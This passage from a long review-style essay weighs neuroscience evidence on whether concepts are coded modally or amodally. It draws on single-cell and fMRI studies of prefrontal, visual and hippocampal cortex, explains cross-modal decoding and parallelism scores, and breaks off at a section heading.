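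Even if single-cell recordings showed V1 neurons firing differently for traffic and birdsong, the format of that information would still be unknown, because Vetter and colleagues never showed their participants anything. Their decoder transferred between hearing and imagining, so it couldn't reveal whether the pattern for the sound of traffic resembles the pattern for the sight of traffic. If it does, the brain has translated the sound into the visual format, as Barsalou would expect. If it doesn't, V1 may hold the information in some other code. Training a decoder on sights and testing it on sounds in the same people would help to decide.

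### Learned categories in the visual cortex of mice

Learned categories raise a different question, because the information comes through the area's own sense but goes beyond what that sense delivers. In *Mouse visual cortex areas represent perceptual and semantic features*, Goltstein, Reinert and colleagues (2021) taught mice to sort striped patterns that differed in the direction and fineness of their stripes. The mice had to lick a spout on the left for one category and on the right for the other. The experimenters chose the boundary between the categories, so any cell whose responses followed it must have been shaped by learning.

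The researchers followed 13,019 neurons in nine visual areas of ten mice over months, before and after the mice learned the categories. Visual neurons already prefer certain stripes. If most patterns in the left category are nearly vertical, a neuron that prefers vertical stripes will fire more for that category even in a mouse that has learned nothing. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate how much of each neuron's firing depended on stripe direction, fineness, category, the mouse's choice, reward and running. They measured category tuning as the degree to which a neuron distinguished the categories beyond what its stripe preferences explained.

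Both kinds of tuning increased with learning, but the postrhinal area, a visual area relatively far from the input from the eyes, was the only one where cells became more tuned to the categories than to the stripes. That result comes from 43 cells in six mice. The change appeared only during the task. When the mice saw the same kinds of patterns outside the task, the cells' tuning was no different from before.

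Because the method images cell bodies, it shows that the area's own neurons changed how they respond, which fMRI couldn't show. What caused the changes is less certain. Many of the neurons that became responsive during learning carried information about the mouse's choice or about reward, neither of which comes from the eyes. In the postrhinal area, cells whose category tuning increased had already been more sensitive to the mouse's choice before it learned the categories, so feedback about decisions may have shaped the tuning. Across all visual areas, however, the correlation between early sensitivity to choice and later category tuning was only 0.12, which accounts for about 1.4% of the variation between cells.

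The category signal could even reflect the mouse's action. A trained mouse usually licks left when it sees a left-category pattern, so category and choice match on every correct trial. They differ only on error trials, and a well-trained mouse makes relatively few errors.

Silencing visual cortex with a drug abolished the mice's ability to sort the patterns, but a mouse that can't see the stripes can't sort them either. A more informative test moved the patterns to a different part of the visual field from the one where the mice had learned the categories. The mice then sorted them slightly but significantly worse, whereas a symbol for "left category" that belonged to no sense should work equally well wherever the pattern appears. Part of the learned skill therefore seems to depend on visual cells with small receptive fields, although these cells may only help discriminate the stripes more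 finely while other cells do the categorising.

The postrhinal cells show that a cell in a sensory area can carry learned content that goes beyond sensory features. That doesn't make them amodal, and nobody tested whether they also responded to sounds or smells from the same category. Recordings from monkeys, where category cells are common in prefrontal cortex, also suggest that sensory areas generally carry little of this information. The postrhinal cells lose their category tuning outside the task, but this doesn't make them amodal under the stability criterion, which depends on whether they keep responding to visual stimuli. A cell can still respond to stripes after it stops distinguishing the categories.

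### Representational drift

Even without training, cells in sensory cortex can slowly change what they respond to, a process neuroscientists call representational drift. Schoonover and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, repeatedly recorded the responses of the same cells in mice to the same smells. A decoder trained on the first day's responses did little better than chance after 32 days. Presenting a smell every day slowed the drift, which sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

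Drift varies between areas and stimuli. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, found that cells in the primary visual cortex of mice kept fairly stable responses to simple gratings over weeks, but their responses to natural films drifted. Goltstein and colleagues also report that visual cells' tuning for stripes was largely stable over months, although response strength varied. Some cells gained or lost a significant response between the measurements before and after learning, more often in the ventral areas, which include the postrhinal area, than in the dorsal ones.

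Drift does not necessarily make a cell amodal under the stability criterion, which requires only that the cell's relation to its sense be stable. A cell that preferred the smell of banana last month and prefers the smell of pine now has responded to smells throughout.

The procedure with one photograph and one bark can't distinguish these two kinds of change. Suppose a visual cell fires 20 spikes per second above its usual rate for vertical stripes and 3 for horizontal ones. A month later, it fires 2 for vertical and 18 for horizontal. If the experimenter tests only vertical stripes, the weakest response divided by the strongest is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1, and the cell seems to have lost its visual response. Testing a range of stripes and comparing the best response in each session gives a ratio of 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9.

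Choosing the best response introduces its own bias, because with enough stimuli even a cell that responds to none of them will fire strongly during one by chance. The experimenter can correct for this by using half of the trials to find the preferred stimulus and the other half to measure the response to it. The stimuli also have to cover the sense well, because a cell that has stopped responding to the eight smells in an experiment may now respond to a smell that wasn't tested, or to none.

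A cell has changed its sense only if it stops responding to one sense altogether and starts responding to another. Drift experiments usually present stimuli to a single sense, so they couldn't detect such a change. In the cross-modal experiments, learning added a sense without removing the original one. The touch cells that came to respond to visual cues still responded to touch, and the monkeys whose visual cortex responded to sounds after 45 minutes of training could still see.

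People blind from birth come closer, since their V1 responds to sounds and not to light, but it never had a visual response to lose. A cell that came to respond to another sense through learning is still a harder case for Wajnerman Paz than a drifting cell, because the new response may last as long as the animal keeps using the association.

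## Prefrontal cortex: responses that change with the task

After learning, the touch cells responded to sights but still responded to touch, so they remained tied to one sense. Wajnerman Paz expects to find cells with no such tie in prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe in front of the areas that control movement. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* (Nieder, 2017) reports that signals from visual, auditory and touch areas converge there. A prefrontal cell could therefore respond to one sense during one task and to another during the next.

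In *An adaptive coding model of neural function in prefrontal cortex*, John Duncan (2001) proposed that cells in large regions of prefrontal cortex adjust their properties to carry only the information that matters for the animal's current task. He called this general principle adaptive coding.

Part of the case for adaptive coding rests on how many cells each task variable takes up. Duncan and the neuroscientist Earl Miller pointed out that in a typical experiment with monkeys, about 30% of the recorded prefrontal cells carry any given variable, such as the category of a picture. If each variable had its own 30%, four variables would need more cells than there are, and monkeys can learn many more than four. So either the same cells serve different tasks, or months of training dedicate cells to whatever the experimenter teaches. To find out which, an experimenter has to record from the same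 cell while the task changes.

### Sorting cats and dogs

Much of the evidence comes from monkeys that learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs. The first report was *Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2001). Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Visual Categorization and the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (2002). They blended pictures of three cats and three dogs by computer, so a picture could be, for example, 60% cat and 40% dog. Any picture that was more than half cat counted as a cat. This separates category from appearance, because a 60% cat looks more like a 60% dog than like a pure cat.

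In each trial, a monkey saw one picture, waited a second and saw another. It had to release a lever if both belonged to the same category. The correct response was the same for two cats as for two dogs, so a cell that fired more for cats during the wait couldn't simply be preparing a movement. The monkeys correctly classified pictures that were 60% cat or 60% dog about 90% of the time.

Of 395 prefrontal cells, 96 fired at different rates for cats and dogs. To check whether cells followed the category or the appearance, Freedman and colleagues compared pictures that were equally far apart in the blend:

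category index = (B − W) ÷ (B + W)

B is the difference in a cell's firing rate between two pictures on opposite sides of the boundary, and W is the difference between two on the same side. Suppose a cell fires 11 times per second for an 80% cat, 10 for a 60% cat and 16 for a 60% dog. Then W is 1, B is 6 and the index is 0.71. A cell whose rate changed evenly from cat to dog would score 0.

The cells that distinguished between individual pictures had an average index of 0.09 while the first picture was visible and 0.16 during the wait. At 0.16, a cell's firing rate changes about 1.4 times as much across the boundary as within a category. This average is modest, but some individual cells separated the categories sharply. On trials the monkeys got wrong, the cells still distinguished cats from dogs while the picture was visible, but not during the wait.

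One monkey then learned to sort the same pictures into three new groups, each built around one cat and one dog. In 103 cells recorded after this training, activity followed the new groups, and the old division into cats and dogs was no longer detectable. The researchers had recorded from different cells in the first stage, though at similar places in the cortex, so the result shows that training changed the area but doesn't show that any single cell switched.

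### One cell, two ways of sorting

In *Prefrontal Cortex Activity during Flexible Categorization*, Roy, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2010) recorded from the same cells while two monkeys switched between two ways of sorting the same pictures. A coloured dot at the start of each trial signalled whether to sort them into cats and dogs or by a second scheme, which paired each cat with a dog. The monkeys had trained for about six months on the first scheme and four on the second.

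Of 536 cells, 157 were sensitive to the categories of only one scheme. Another 38 were sensitive to both at the same stage of the trial, about as many as Roy and colleagues expected by chance, and 11 were sensitive to the two schemes at different stages. Most category cells therefore seemed to specialise in one scheme. Their sensitivity weakened but didn't disappear when the monkey was using the other scheme. The average category index during the wait fell from 0.16 to 0.08, still clearly above zero.

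In *Representation of Multiple, Independent Categories in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Cromer, Roy and Miller (2010) had monkeys sort animals into cats and dogs, and cars into sports cars and sedans, two distinctions the monkeys couldn't confuse. They found that 44% of the category cells were sensitive to both distinctions, compared with 24% in the earlier experiment. Cromer and colleagues suggest that prefrontal cells take part in several categorisations by default, and that separate groups of cells take over when the categories conflict.

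The contrast is less sharp once we account for how common category cells were in each experiment. Of the 455 cells in the second experiment, 167 distinguished the animals and 173 distinguished the cars. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect about 63 cells (167 × 173 ÷ 455) to have both.

| | Roy and colleagues: same animals, two schemes | Cromer and colleagues: animals and cars |
|---|---|---|
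| Cells recorded | 536 | 455 |
| Sensitive to one distinction only | 157 | 132 |
| Sensitive to both | 49 | 104 |
| Expected to be sensitive to both if unrelated | 30 | 63 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The expected numbers are a little too low, because some of the recorded cells didn't respond to anything in the task. But that affects both experiments, and the ratio is the same in each. So at least some of the extra overlap in the second experiment comes from category cells being more common to begin with.

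### Rules and combinations

Prefrontal cells can also encode a rule, which is more abstract than a category of pictures. Wallis, Anderson and Miller (2001), in *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules*, taught monkeys to respond if two pictures were the same under one rule, and if they were different under the other. According to MIT News, a sip of juice or a tone before each test signalled which rule to use. Each rule had cues from more than one sense, so a cell that fired for a rule regardless of the cue wasn't just responding to a taste or a sound. The monkeys could apply the rules to pictures they had never seen, and prefrontal activity reflected the rule more often than any other variable.

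Wallis and Miller (2003), in *From rule to response*, also found rule cells in premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. The rule signals there were stronger and appeared earlier than in prefrontal cortex.

The same task shows why a brain might need cells that depend on several variables at once. Suppose a cell controls the monkey's response. It receives a signal of strength *a* when the rule is "same" and a signal of strength *b* when the pictures match, and it triggers the response if the total exceeds a threshold *T*.

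| Rule | Pictures | Total signal | Should the monkey respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" | Match | a + b | Yes |
| "Different" | Don't match | 0 | Yes |
| "Same" | Don't match | a | No |
| "Different" | Match | b | No |

The two "yes" totals must each exceed *T*, so their sum, *a* + *b*, must be more than 2*T*. The two "no" totals must each be at most *T*, so their sum, also *a* + *b*, can be at most 2*T*. No choice of strengths satisfies both conditions. The problem disappears if another cell fires only for a particular combination, such as the rule "same" together with a match, and passes that signal on.

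Neuroscientists call this dependence on several variables mixed selectivity. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed that it was common in prefrontal recordings from monkeys remembering sequences of pictures. They could still decode a variable from the population after removing individual cells' selectivity for it from the data. On error trials, the population's activity varied in fewer independent ways, which suggests that the monkeys relied on mixed selectivity to do the task.

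Population activity can also change within a single trial. Stokes and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, tracked the pattern of activity across many prefrontal cells after a cue showed monkeys which rule applied. The response to the next picture at first depended on which picture it was, but the same picture then led to different patterns under different rules.

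### Human imaging and recent recordings

In people, the evidence comes mostly from fMRI. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2011) decoded which stimulus people were judging from activity patterns in the frontal and parietal lobes. Decoding worked better when the stimuli were hard to tell apart, so these areas seem to carry more information about a distinction when it is harder to make. *Adaptive coding in the human brain* (2018) reports that overlapping sets of voxels in these areas carried information about different features of an object.

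Overlapping voxels are weak evidence for adaptive cells, because a voxel averages over thousands of cells. Roy and colleagues found a group of cells for each of the two sorting schemes in the same part of prefrontal cortex. A voxel containing both groups would carry information about whichever scheme the monkey was using, even if no cell switched between schemes.

Recent single-cell recordings support the idea that prefrontal responses change with the task. Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, found that prefrontal activity reflected which task the animal was doing, and that cells processed the stimuli differently depending on the task. *Reversed functional gradient in primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) compared monkeys remembering a location with and without a second task. Some cells,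 mainly in the posterior and middle parts of lateral prefrontal cortex, became more selective for the location when there was a second task. The frontmost part did not show this change.

Changing the task can also separate a judgment from the movement that reports it. In *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex* (2024), monkeys judged the tilt of a pattern and reported their choice with an eye movement, and the researchers varied which movement stood for which choice. Prefrontal activity first reflected the choice and only later the planned movement. The judgment was therefore not tied to a particular action, although it was always about something the monkey saw.

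### Cells that link the senses

Nieder reviews several experiments that did involve more than one sense. Joaquín Fuster and colleagues trained monkeys to associate high and low tones with red and green. The monkeys heard a tone, remembered it for ten seconds and chose the colour that went with it. In 2000 they reported that many prefrontal cells that responded selectively to a tone also responded to the colour paired with it. This relation was weaker when the monkeys chose wrongly.

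Lizabeth Romanski's group studied a more natural pairing, monkeys' faces and voices. Some cells in the lower part of lateral prefrontal cortex responded while a monkey was remembering a particular combination of face and voice. When the researchers temporarily inactivated this region by cooling it, the monkey did significantly worse on the task, so the region contributes to performing it.

Frontal cells may also explain how monkeys can compare the frequency of a vibration with that of a sound, although the primary areas for touch and hearing each carry information only about their own sense. Vergara and colleagues recorded from the pre-supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, which has direct connections with prefrontal cortex. Almost half of the cells that were selective in the task encoded the frequency of both vibrations and sounds during the wait between stimuli.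 Nearly half of these, or about a quarter of all the selective cells, used a similar code for touch and hearing, with a firing rate that rose with frequency for both senses or fell for both.

All of these cells are cross-modal, but the experiments don't show that they are amodal. The tone and colour cells could be conjunctive cells or members of assemblies that formed when the monkeys learned the pairs, and so could the face and voice cells. To count as amodal under the stability criterion, they would also have to lose their responses when the task changed.

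### Losing a distinction or losing a sense

Nearly all the experiments that changed the task used pictures. When Roy's monkeys switched category schemes, the cells distinguished the old categories less well, but their average firing across all the pictures hardly changed. Like the postrhinal cells in mice, they still responded to visual stimuli but had lost part of a visual distinction.

Other evidence has the same limitation. *Multi-item Memory in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (Warden, 2006) describes cells that carried information about images in one task but not in another, and both tasks were visual. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (2026) summarises the evidence for adaptive coding by noting that a cell may code one visual feature in one task and a quite different feature in another. If both features are visual, the cell has a stable relation to sight, just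 as the drifting smell cells did to smell.

Wajnerman Paz can reply by combining two findings. Some prefrontal cells respond to stimuli from more than one sense, and prefrontal cells generally respond less to stimuli that don't matter for the task. *Representation of Spatial and Feature Information in the Monkey Dorsal and Ventral Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) cites several experiments that show this reduced response. So at least some cells that respond to both tones and colours probably lose both responses when neither matters.

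This prediction is reasonable but unconfirmed. Cromer and colleagues wrote in 2010 that it remained to be seen whether individual prefrontal cells categorise stimuli from several senses. A direct test would start with cells that respond to both tones and colours in Fuster's task. The monkey would then do a second task with the same tones and colours, but in which only a touch on the hand matters. Cells that stopped responding to the tones and colours and began to carry information about the touch would be what Wajnerman Paz is looking for. Cells that only responded less to the tones and colours would be harder to classify.

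### The cell and the population

Even if the experiment finds cells with no lasting relation to any sense, those cells might not represent anything by themselves. For example, a cell might fire 20 times per second for cats and 5 for dogs under one rule, and the reverse under another. If the rules are equally common, its average rate is 12.5 for both animals. Another brain area could not distinguish the animals from this cell's signal alone, but it could do so every time if it also received a signal for the rule.

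The content "cat" then belongs to the cells together, so it makes no sense to call a single cell amodal. Applying the criterion to the whole population instead may reverse the verdict, because a population can carry a visual category reliably across tasks even when many of its cells respond differently from task to task.

*Non-overlapping sets of neurons encode behavioral response determinants across different tasks* (2023) reports that largely different cells in monkeys' posterior medial prefrontal cortex carried the same information in two tasks. Both tasks required the location of a cue and the tactics to apply to it, but presented the two pieces in opposite orders. No single cell has to be the brain's permanent symbol for a location if other cells can represent that location in another task.

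An amodal theorist could answer by comparing adaptive cells to a computer's memory. A memory location may hold the brightness of a pixel now and a bank balance a moment later, both in binary. Its format stays the same as its content changes, and that format isn't specific to any sense. If adaptive cells work this way, their lack of stable content is no objection to the amodal view, and their flexibility is what we would expect of a general-purpose code.

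This is the best argument for linking adaptive coding to an amodal format, but it assumes that the format stays the same when the content changes. A cell might use a visual code during a visual task and an auditory code during an auditory one. Its code would then always be modal, even though the cell had no stable relation to any one sense.

In a study of vision, Roy and colleagues measured how similarly the category cells responded to different pictures, using a correlation that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. When the cells' preferred scheme was relevant, the average correlation during the wait was 0.38 for pictures derived from the same animal and 0.26 for pictures that shared only a category. When the scheme was irrelevant, they fell to 0.32 and 0.11. The cells therefore kept most of their information about appearance but lost much of their information about category.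 We would expect this if a visual code remained present as the categories changed. It would be harder to explain if the cells stored only an arbitrary symbol for each category.

### Visual areas change with the task too

A response that changes with the task is not enough to make a cell amodal, because some cells in visual cortex also respond this way. *Task Dependence of Visual and Category Representations in Prefrontal and Inferior Temporal Cortices* (McKee, Riesenhuber and colleagues, 2014) compared prefrontal cortex with inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area important for recognising objects. In one condition, monkeys had to sort the cat and dog pictures. In the other, they saw the pictures but only had to keep their eyes on the screen to get juice.

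The average firing rate changed between the conditions in 41 of 68 prefrontal cells (60%) and 106 of 182 inferior temporal cells (58%), so sensitivity to the task was about equally common in both areas. But the average category index in prefrontal cortex was 0.063 when the monkeys were sorting and −0.026 when they were only looking, whereas in inferior temporal cortex it was close to zero in both conditions. A small category effect did appear in inferior temporal cortex late in the presentation of the picture, and McKee and colleagues suggest that it could be due to feedback from other areas, such as prefrontal or parietal cortex.

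Feedback of this kind may reach much earlier areas. *Feedback from human posterior parietal cortex enables visuospatial category representations* reports that category information in people's primary visual cortex depends on signals from the parietal lobe. The postrhinal cells in mice also distinguished learned categories only during the task.

A defender of the criterion can say that these are differences of degree. Cells in inferior temporal cortex distinguish the pictures in much the same way whatever the task, whereas prefrontal cells start or stop making some distinctions entirely when the task changes. This fairly describes McKee and colleagues' data, and it supports Duncan's claim that prefrontal cortex is unusually adaptive.

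But the criterion doesn't depend on whether cells still distinguish the categories, and prefrontal cells also keep responding to pictures when the categories no longer matter, though slightly less strongly. When the monkeys were only looking, a decoder could still read the category from prefrontal activity better than chance. If continued responses to pictures keep the temporal cells in the visual class, they should keep these prefrontal cells there too.

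### Prefrontal cells that don't adapt

Asaad and colleagues found that some cells in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex encoded a shape's identity regardless of which task a monkey was doing. The monkeys switched between tasks that used the same shapes, sometimes as something to remember and sometimes as an instruction for an eye movement.

Prefrontal cells are not interchangeable, and their preferences can exist before any training. *Local organization of spatial and shape information in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports that neighbouring prefrontal cells in untrained monkeys tend to prefer similar stimuli. It also cites evidence that groups of cells with similar properties stay fairly stable across tasks. *Encoding of visual stimuli and behavioral goals in distinct anatomical areas* (2025) reports that cells carrying the behavioural rule were spread throughout ventrolateral prefrontal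 cortex, but that its subregions were most sensitive to different information.

Some of what looks like adaptation may also be slow learning. In *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization*, Reinert, Hübener and colleagues (2021) followed the same cells in mice, starting before the animals had learned any categories. The cells gradually became selective for the categories, and some responded to nothing else in the task. If the brain had assigned these cells just for the current task, we would expect the selectivity to appear much faster. The monkeys that sorted cats and dogs had also trained for months, so their category cells may hold lasting knowledge that affects the cells' responses more in some tasks than in others.

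None of this refutes Duncan, who claimed only that adaptive coding may be a principle of large regions of prefrontal cortex. That claim allows some cells there to have preferences before a task begins. Wajnerman Paz can also accept this evidence, because the stability criterion classifies individual cells, so prefrontal cortex could contain visual, multimodal and amodal cells.

This reply preserves the criterion, but the best candidates for concepts still count as modal, which is the same problem that concept cells raised. The adaptive cells seem better suited to applying knowledge than to storing it.

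An amodal theorist might do better to look for the properties that symbols are supposed to have. *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* (2026) does this in monkeys that drew figures from simple strokes. The researchers recorded from eight frontal regions and looked for activity that stayed the same for a type of stroke however the monkey carried it out, that separated the types sharply, and that recombined when the monkey put strokes together in new ways. All three properties were strongest in ventral premotor cortex, not prefrontal cortex. Theorists who count action as a modality could call this code modal, since it represents movements in an area that helps prepare them. But it is more like the symbols Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind than a prefrontal cell that merely changes its preferences.

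## Activity patterns that generalise across the senses

If many prefrontal cells represent "cat" together, a code that is independent of the senses might exist only in their combined activity. Such a code would require the activity for cats to differ from the activity for dogs in the same way whether a person sees or hears the animals, even if seeing a cat and hearing one produce different activity. Researchers test this by training a decoder to tell cats from dogs using activity recorded while people see them, then applying it to activity recorded while people hear them.

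### Overlapping activation

Many frontal and parietal areas become active both in tasks with pictures and in tasks with sounds. But such an area, like a single voxel, may contain separate groups of cells for each sense.

Researchers checked for such groups in four fMRI experiments with a total of 34 participants. In two of the experiments, participants responded to sounds by speaking a syllable and to faces by pressing a button. The other two paired the senses with different responses. The researchers chose 18 frontal and parietal regions that were active in both tasks and trained a decoder to identify the task from the activity pattern within each region. In the pooled data, the decoder succeeded in 14 of the 18 regions.

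The other four regions were in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex next to the frontal lobe. The researchers see them as candidates for amodal processing. But the data from these regions were between 0.7 and 8 times as likely if the region distinguished the tasks as if it didn't, so for some of them the evidence somewhat favours a difference between the tasks. A safer conclusion is that they carry much less information about the task than the other 14, where this ratio was roughly a thousand times higher or more. Sense and response varied together, so in those 14 regions the decoder may have picked up the difference between speaking and pressing a button.

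If a region's activity doesn't show whether a stimulus was seen or heard, the region might use the same code for sights and sounds, or it might carry no information about the stimuli at all. To find a shared code for dogs, researchers have to be able to tell from the region's activity that the stimulus was a dog.

### Training on one sense and testing on another

Most of the decoders in this work are linear. They multiply the activity of each neuron or voxel by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Training sets the weights and the threshold.

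Fairhall and Caramazza applied cross-modal decoding to words and pictures. An experimenter could similarly train a decoder to tell dogs from cars using neural responses to pictures, then test it on responses to barks and engine sounds. The decoder also has to work on new picture trials, because otherwise it has learned nothing that could transfer. A useless decoder will sometimes score 53% by luck when guessing would give 50%, so experimenters shuffle the labels many times, repeat the analysis and check whether the real accuracy exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones.

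An example with two imaginary neurons shows what the method can detect. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the firing rates of the first and second neuron.

| Arrangement | Seen dog | Seen car | Heard dog | Heard car | Accuracy on heard items after training on seen ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (5, 4) | (1, 4) | 100% |
| Swapped | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | (5, 4) | 0% |
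| Separate | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 5) | (1, 1) | 50% |
| Mixed | (6, 8) | (2, 4) | (9, 5) | (5, 1) | 100% |

In the parallel arrangement, a decoder trained on the seen items learns that a rate above 3 in the first neuron means "dog", and the same rule works for the heard items. But the second neuron fires once for anything seen and four times for anything heard, so the population's activity still differs between the senses. Successful transfer therefore doesn't mean that a population has discarded information about which sense the content came through.

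The swapped arrangement exchanges the two heard items. A decoder trained and tested on sounds alone still works perfectly, but one trained on pictures now gets every sound wrong. Accuracy this far below chance shows that the same cells encode the category with the opposite sign.

### The parallelism score

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) gave this kind of test a general form, which they call cross-condition generalisation. They train a decoder to identify a variable in some conditions of an experiment, then test it in conditions not used in training. They count the variable as abstract if the decoder performs significantly better in the new conditions than it would if the conditions had random activity patterns. Cross-modal decoding is the case in which the training and test conditions involve different senses.

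They also measure the geometry directly. Subtracting the rates for the seen car from those for the seen dog gives a coding direction, the change in activity that distinguishes the categories. In the parallel arrangement it is (4, 0) for sight and (4, 0) for hearing. The *parallelism score* is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

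For the parallel arrangement this is 16 ÷ (4 × 4), or 1. In the swapped arrangement the heard direction is (−4, 0), so the score is −1. In the separate arrangement it is (0, 4), at a right angle to the seen direction, so the score is 0. In a large population, random directions are usually close to right angles, so a score well above 0 is a sign of structure. With more than two pairs of conditions, an experimenter can match them up in several ways. Bernardi and colleagues report the highest score from any matching and compare it with the scores from shuffled data.

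A high score usually goes with good transfer but doesn't guarantee it. If the heard dog were (9, 4) and the heard car (5, 4), the directions would still be parallel, but both sounds would be above the threshold of 3, so the decoder would classify both as dogs. Subtracting each sense's average activity before decoding solves this problem.

The mixed arrangement shows why populations need to be tested separately from single neurons. Each neuron responds to both category and sense, a mixed selectivity that is common in prefrontal cortex. The first neuron alone would misclassify the heard car, and the second alone would misclassify the heard dog. But their rates sum to 14 for both dogs and 6 for both cars, so the category transfers perfectly even though neither neuron is supramodal.

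In the separate arrangement, the first neuron responds only to seen dogs and the second only to heard ones, so a decoder trained on their responses to sights fails on sounds. But a voxel containing equal numbers of both kinds of cell would add their rates, giving 6 for a dog and 2 for a car, whether seen or heard, so a decoder trained on voxels would transfer perfectly. Cross-modal decoding from fMRI therefore can't show that single neurons use the same code for sight and sound.

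### Generalisation between task conditions

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 cells in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for only two of the pictures. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four pictures changed at once without any signal, so the monkeys had to work out which of two sets of rules, or contexts, applied. After seeing one or more pictures under the new rules, they immediately did better than chance on the others.

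Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Ordinary decoding, which trains and tests on different trials of the same conditions, worked for nearly all 35 divisions, including many that had no meaning in the task, but transfer worked for very few. Just before a new picture appeared, the context and the reward value of the previous trial transferred in all three areas. The previous response transferred only in the two prefrontal areas, although ordinary decoding also worked for it in the hippocampus.

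After the picture appeared, a decoder could still identify the context from dorsolateral prefrontal cells with about 90% accuracy, but transfer fell to chance. A population can therefore encode a variable very clearly in a form that does not generalise, and it can change from one form to the other in about a second. If generalisation is the test of an abstract code, experimenters have to specify when the code is abstract as well as where.

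The geometry may matter for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, transfer accuracy for context was lower by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.07 in the hippocampus and by 0.06 and 0.05 in the prefrontal areas. These drops weren't significant, but the estimates were much noisier, so the result is better evidence that generalisation is linked to correct performance than that ordinary decoding isn't.

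Such patterns may come from the demands of a task. Bernardi and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. In the network's last internal layer, a decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups, but only the two splits that the network had to report transferred to digits the decoder had not been trained on. Although a 1 and a 3 don't look alike, having to give them the same answer was enough to make their patterns parallel. People who have to press the same key for a bark and for a picture of a dog might likewise develop a shared pattern during the experiment.

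Studies of people provide similar evidence. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded cells in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex of neurosurgical patients who had to infer a hidden context. Only the hippocampus represented several task variables in a generalising form, and only after the patients had learned to make the inference. Learning from spoken or written instructions produced much the same neural geometry as learning by trial and error. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, found hippocampal cells with mixed responses to the patient's gaze direction and to the positions of a player, prey and predator in a computer game.

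These experiments tested generalisation across contexts or positions, and the relevant stimuli were visual, so they can't show that a code is supramodal. A visual code could represent context along parallel directions for pictures that lead to a reward and pictures that don't. The evidence from frontal cells that compare vibrations with sounds comes closer, because a cell whose firing rate rises with frequency in both touch and hearing contributes to parallel directions, while a cell whose rate rises in one and falls in the other makes the directions less parallel.

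### Seen and heard

In *Modality-Independent Coding Of Concepts In Prefrontal Cortex*, Jung, Larsen and Walther presented people with pictures of scenes and sounds from scenes. Decoders could identify the category of a seen or heard scene from activity in sensory areas and in several temporal, parietal and prefrontal regions. But the patterns for seen and heard scenes of the same category were similar only in prefrontal cortex. In the middle and superior frontal gyri, the decoders' errors were also closely related to how people categorised the scenes.

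Vetter and colleagues decoded sounds from early visual cortex. If the brain translated the sound of a scene into the visual format, seen and heard scenes should have similar patterns in visual areas, but Jung and colleagues found no such similarity. This is evidence against translation, though not decisive evidence, because the reactivated part of the pattern may be too weak for fMRI to detect.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results about prefrontal cortex. In Simanova (2014), people sorted animals and tools presented as photographs, natural sounds, spoken names and written names. Decoders trained on some of these formats could tell animals from tools in the others, using activity in left inferior temporal cortex and in frontal regions. Activity in the same voxels also distinguished animals from tools when people recalled the objects from memory.

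By contrast, *Distinct roles of temporal and frontoparietal cortex in representing actions* reports that decoders could identify actions from videos and from sentences in several frontal and parietal regions, but transferred between the two only in the back part of the left temporal lobe. In the frontal and parietal regions, the data were about five to nine times as likely if there was no transfer as if there was some. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, likewise found that frontal and parietal regions coded what people had to do with a stimulus differently for sights and sounds, even though the rules were conceptually the same.

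Differences in the content being represented may explain some of this disagreement. Participants already know how a forest looks and sounds, and that a photograph of a hammer and the word "hammer" refer to the same tool. They have no such prior knowledge of a rule that links arbitrary stimuli to responses, and they can follow it in each sense without connecting the two versions. However, the actions in the videos and sentences were familiar, so this explanation doesn't cover every case. The tasks also differed, and prefrontal responses depend heavily on the task.

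Successful transfer may also come partly from participants' responses. Lavan (2017), in *Hearing faces and seeing voices*, discusses an experiment by Hasan and colleagues in which five participants saw or heard four familiar people saying the syllable "had". Transfer between faces and voices worked in the left inferior frontal gyrus, the right supramarginal gyrus and several parts of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the temporal lobe. On every trial, though, participants had to choose which of the four people they had seen or heard. If they used the same name or key for a person's face and voice, a decoder could use that. Experimenters can rule out the key by randomly changing which key stands for which person and showing the assignment only after the stimulus.

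### Pictures and captions

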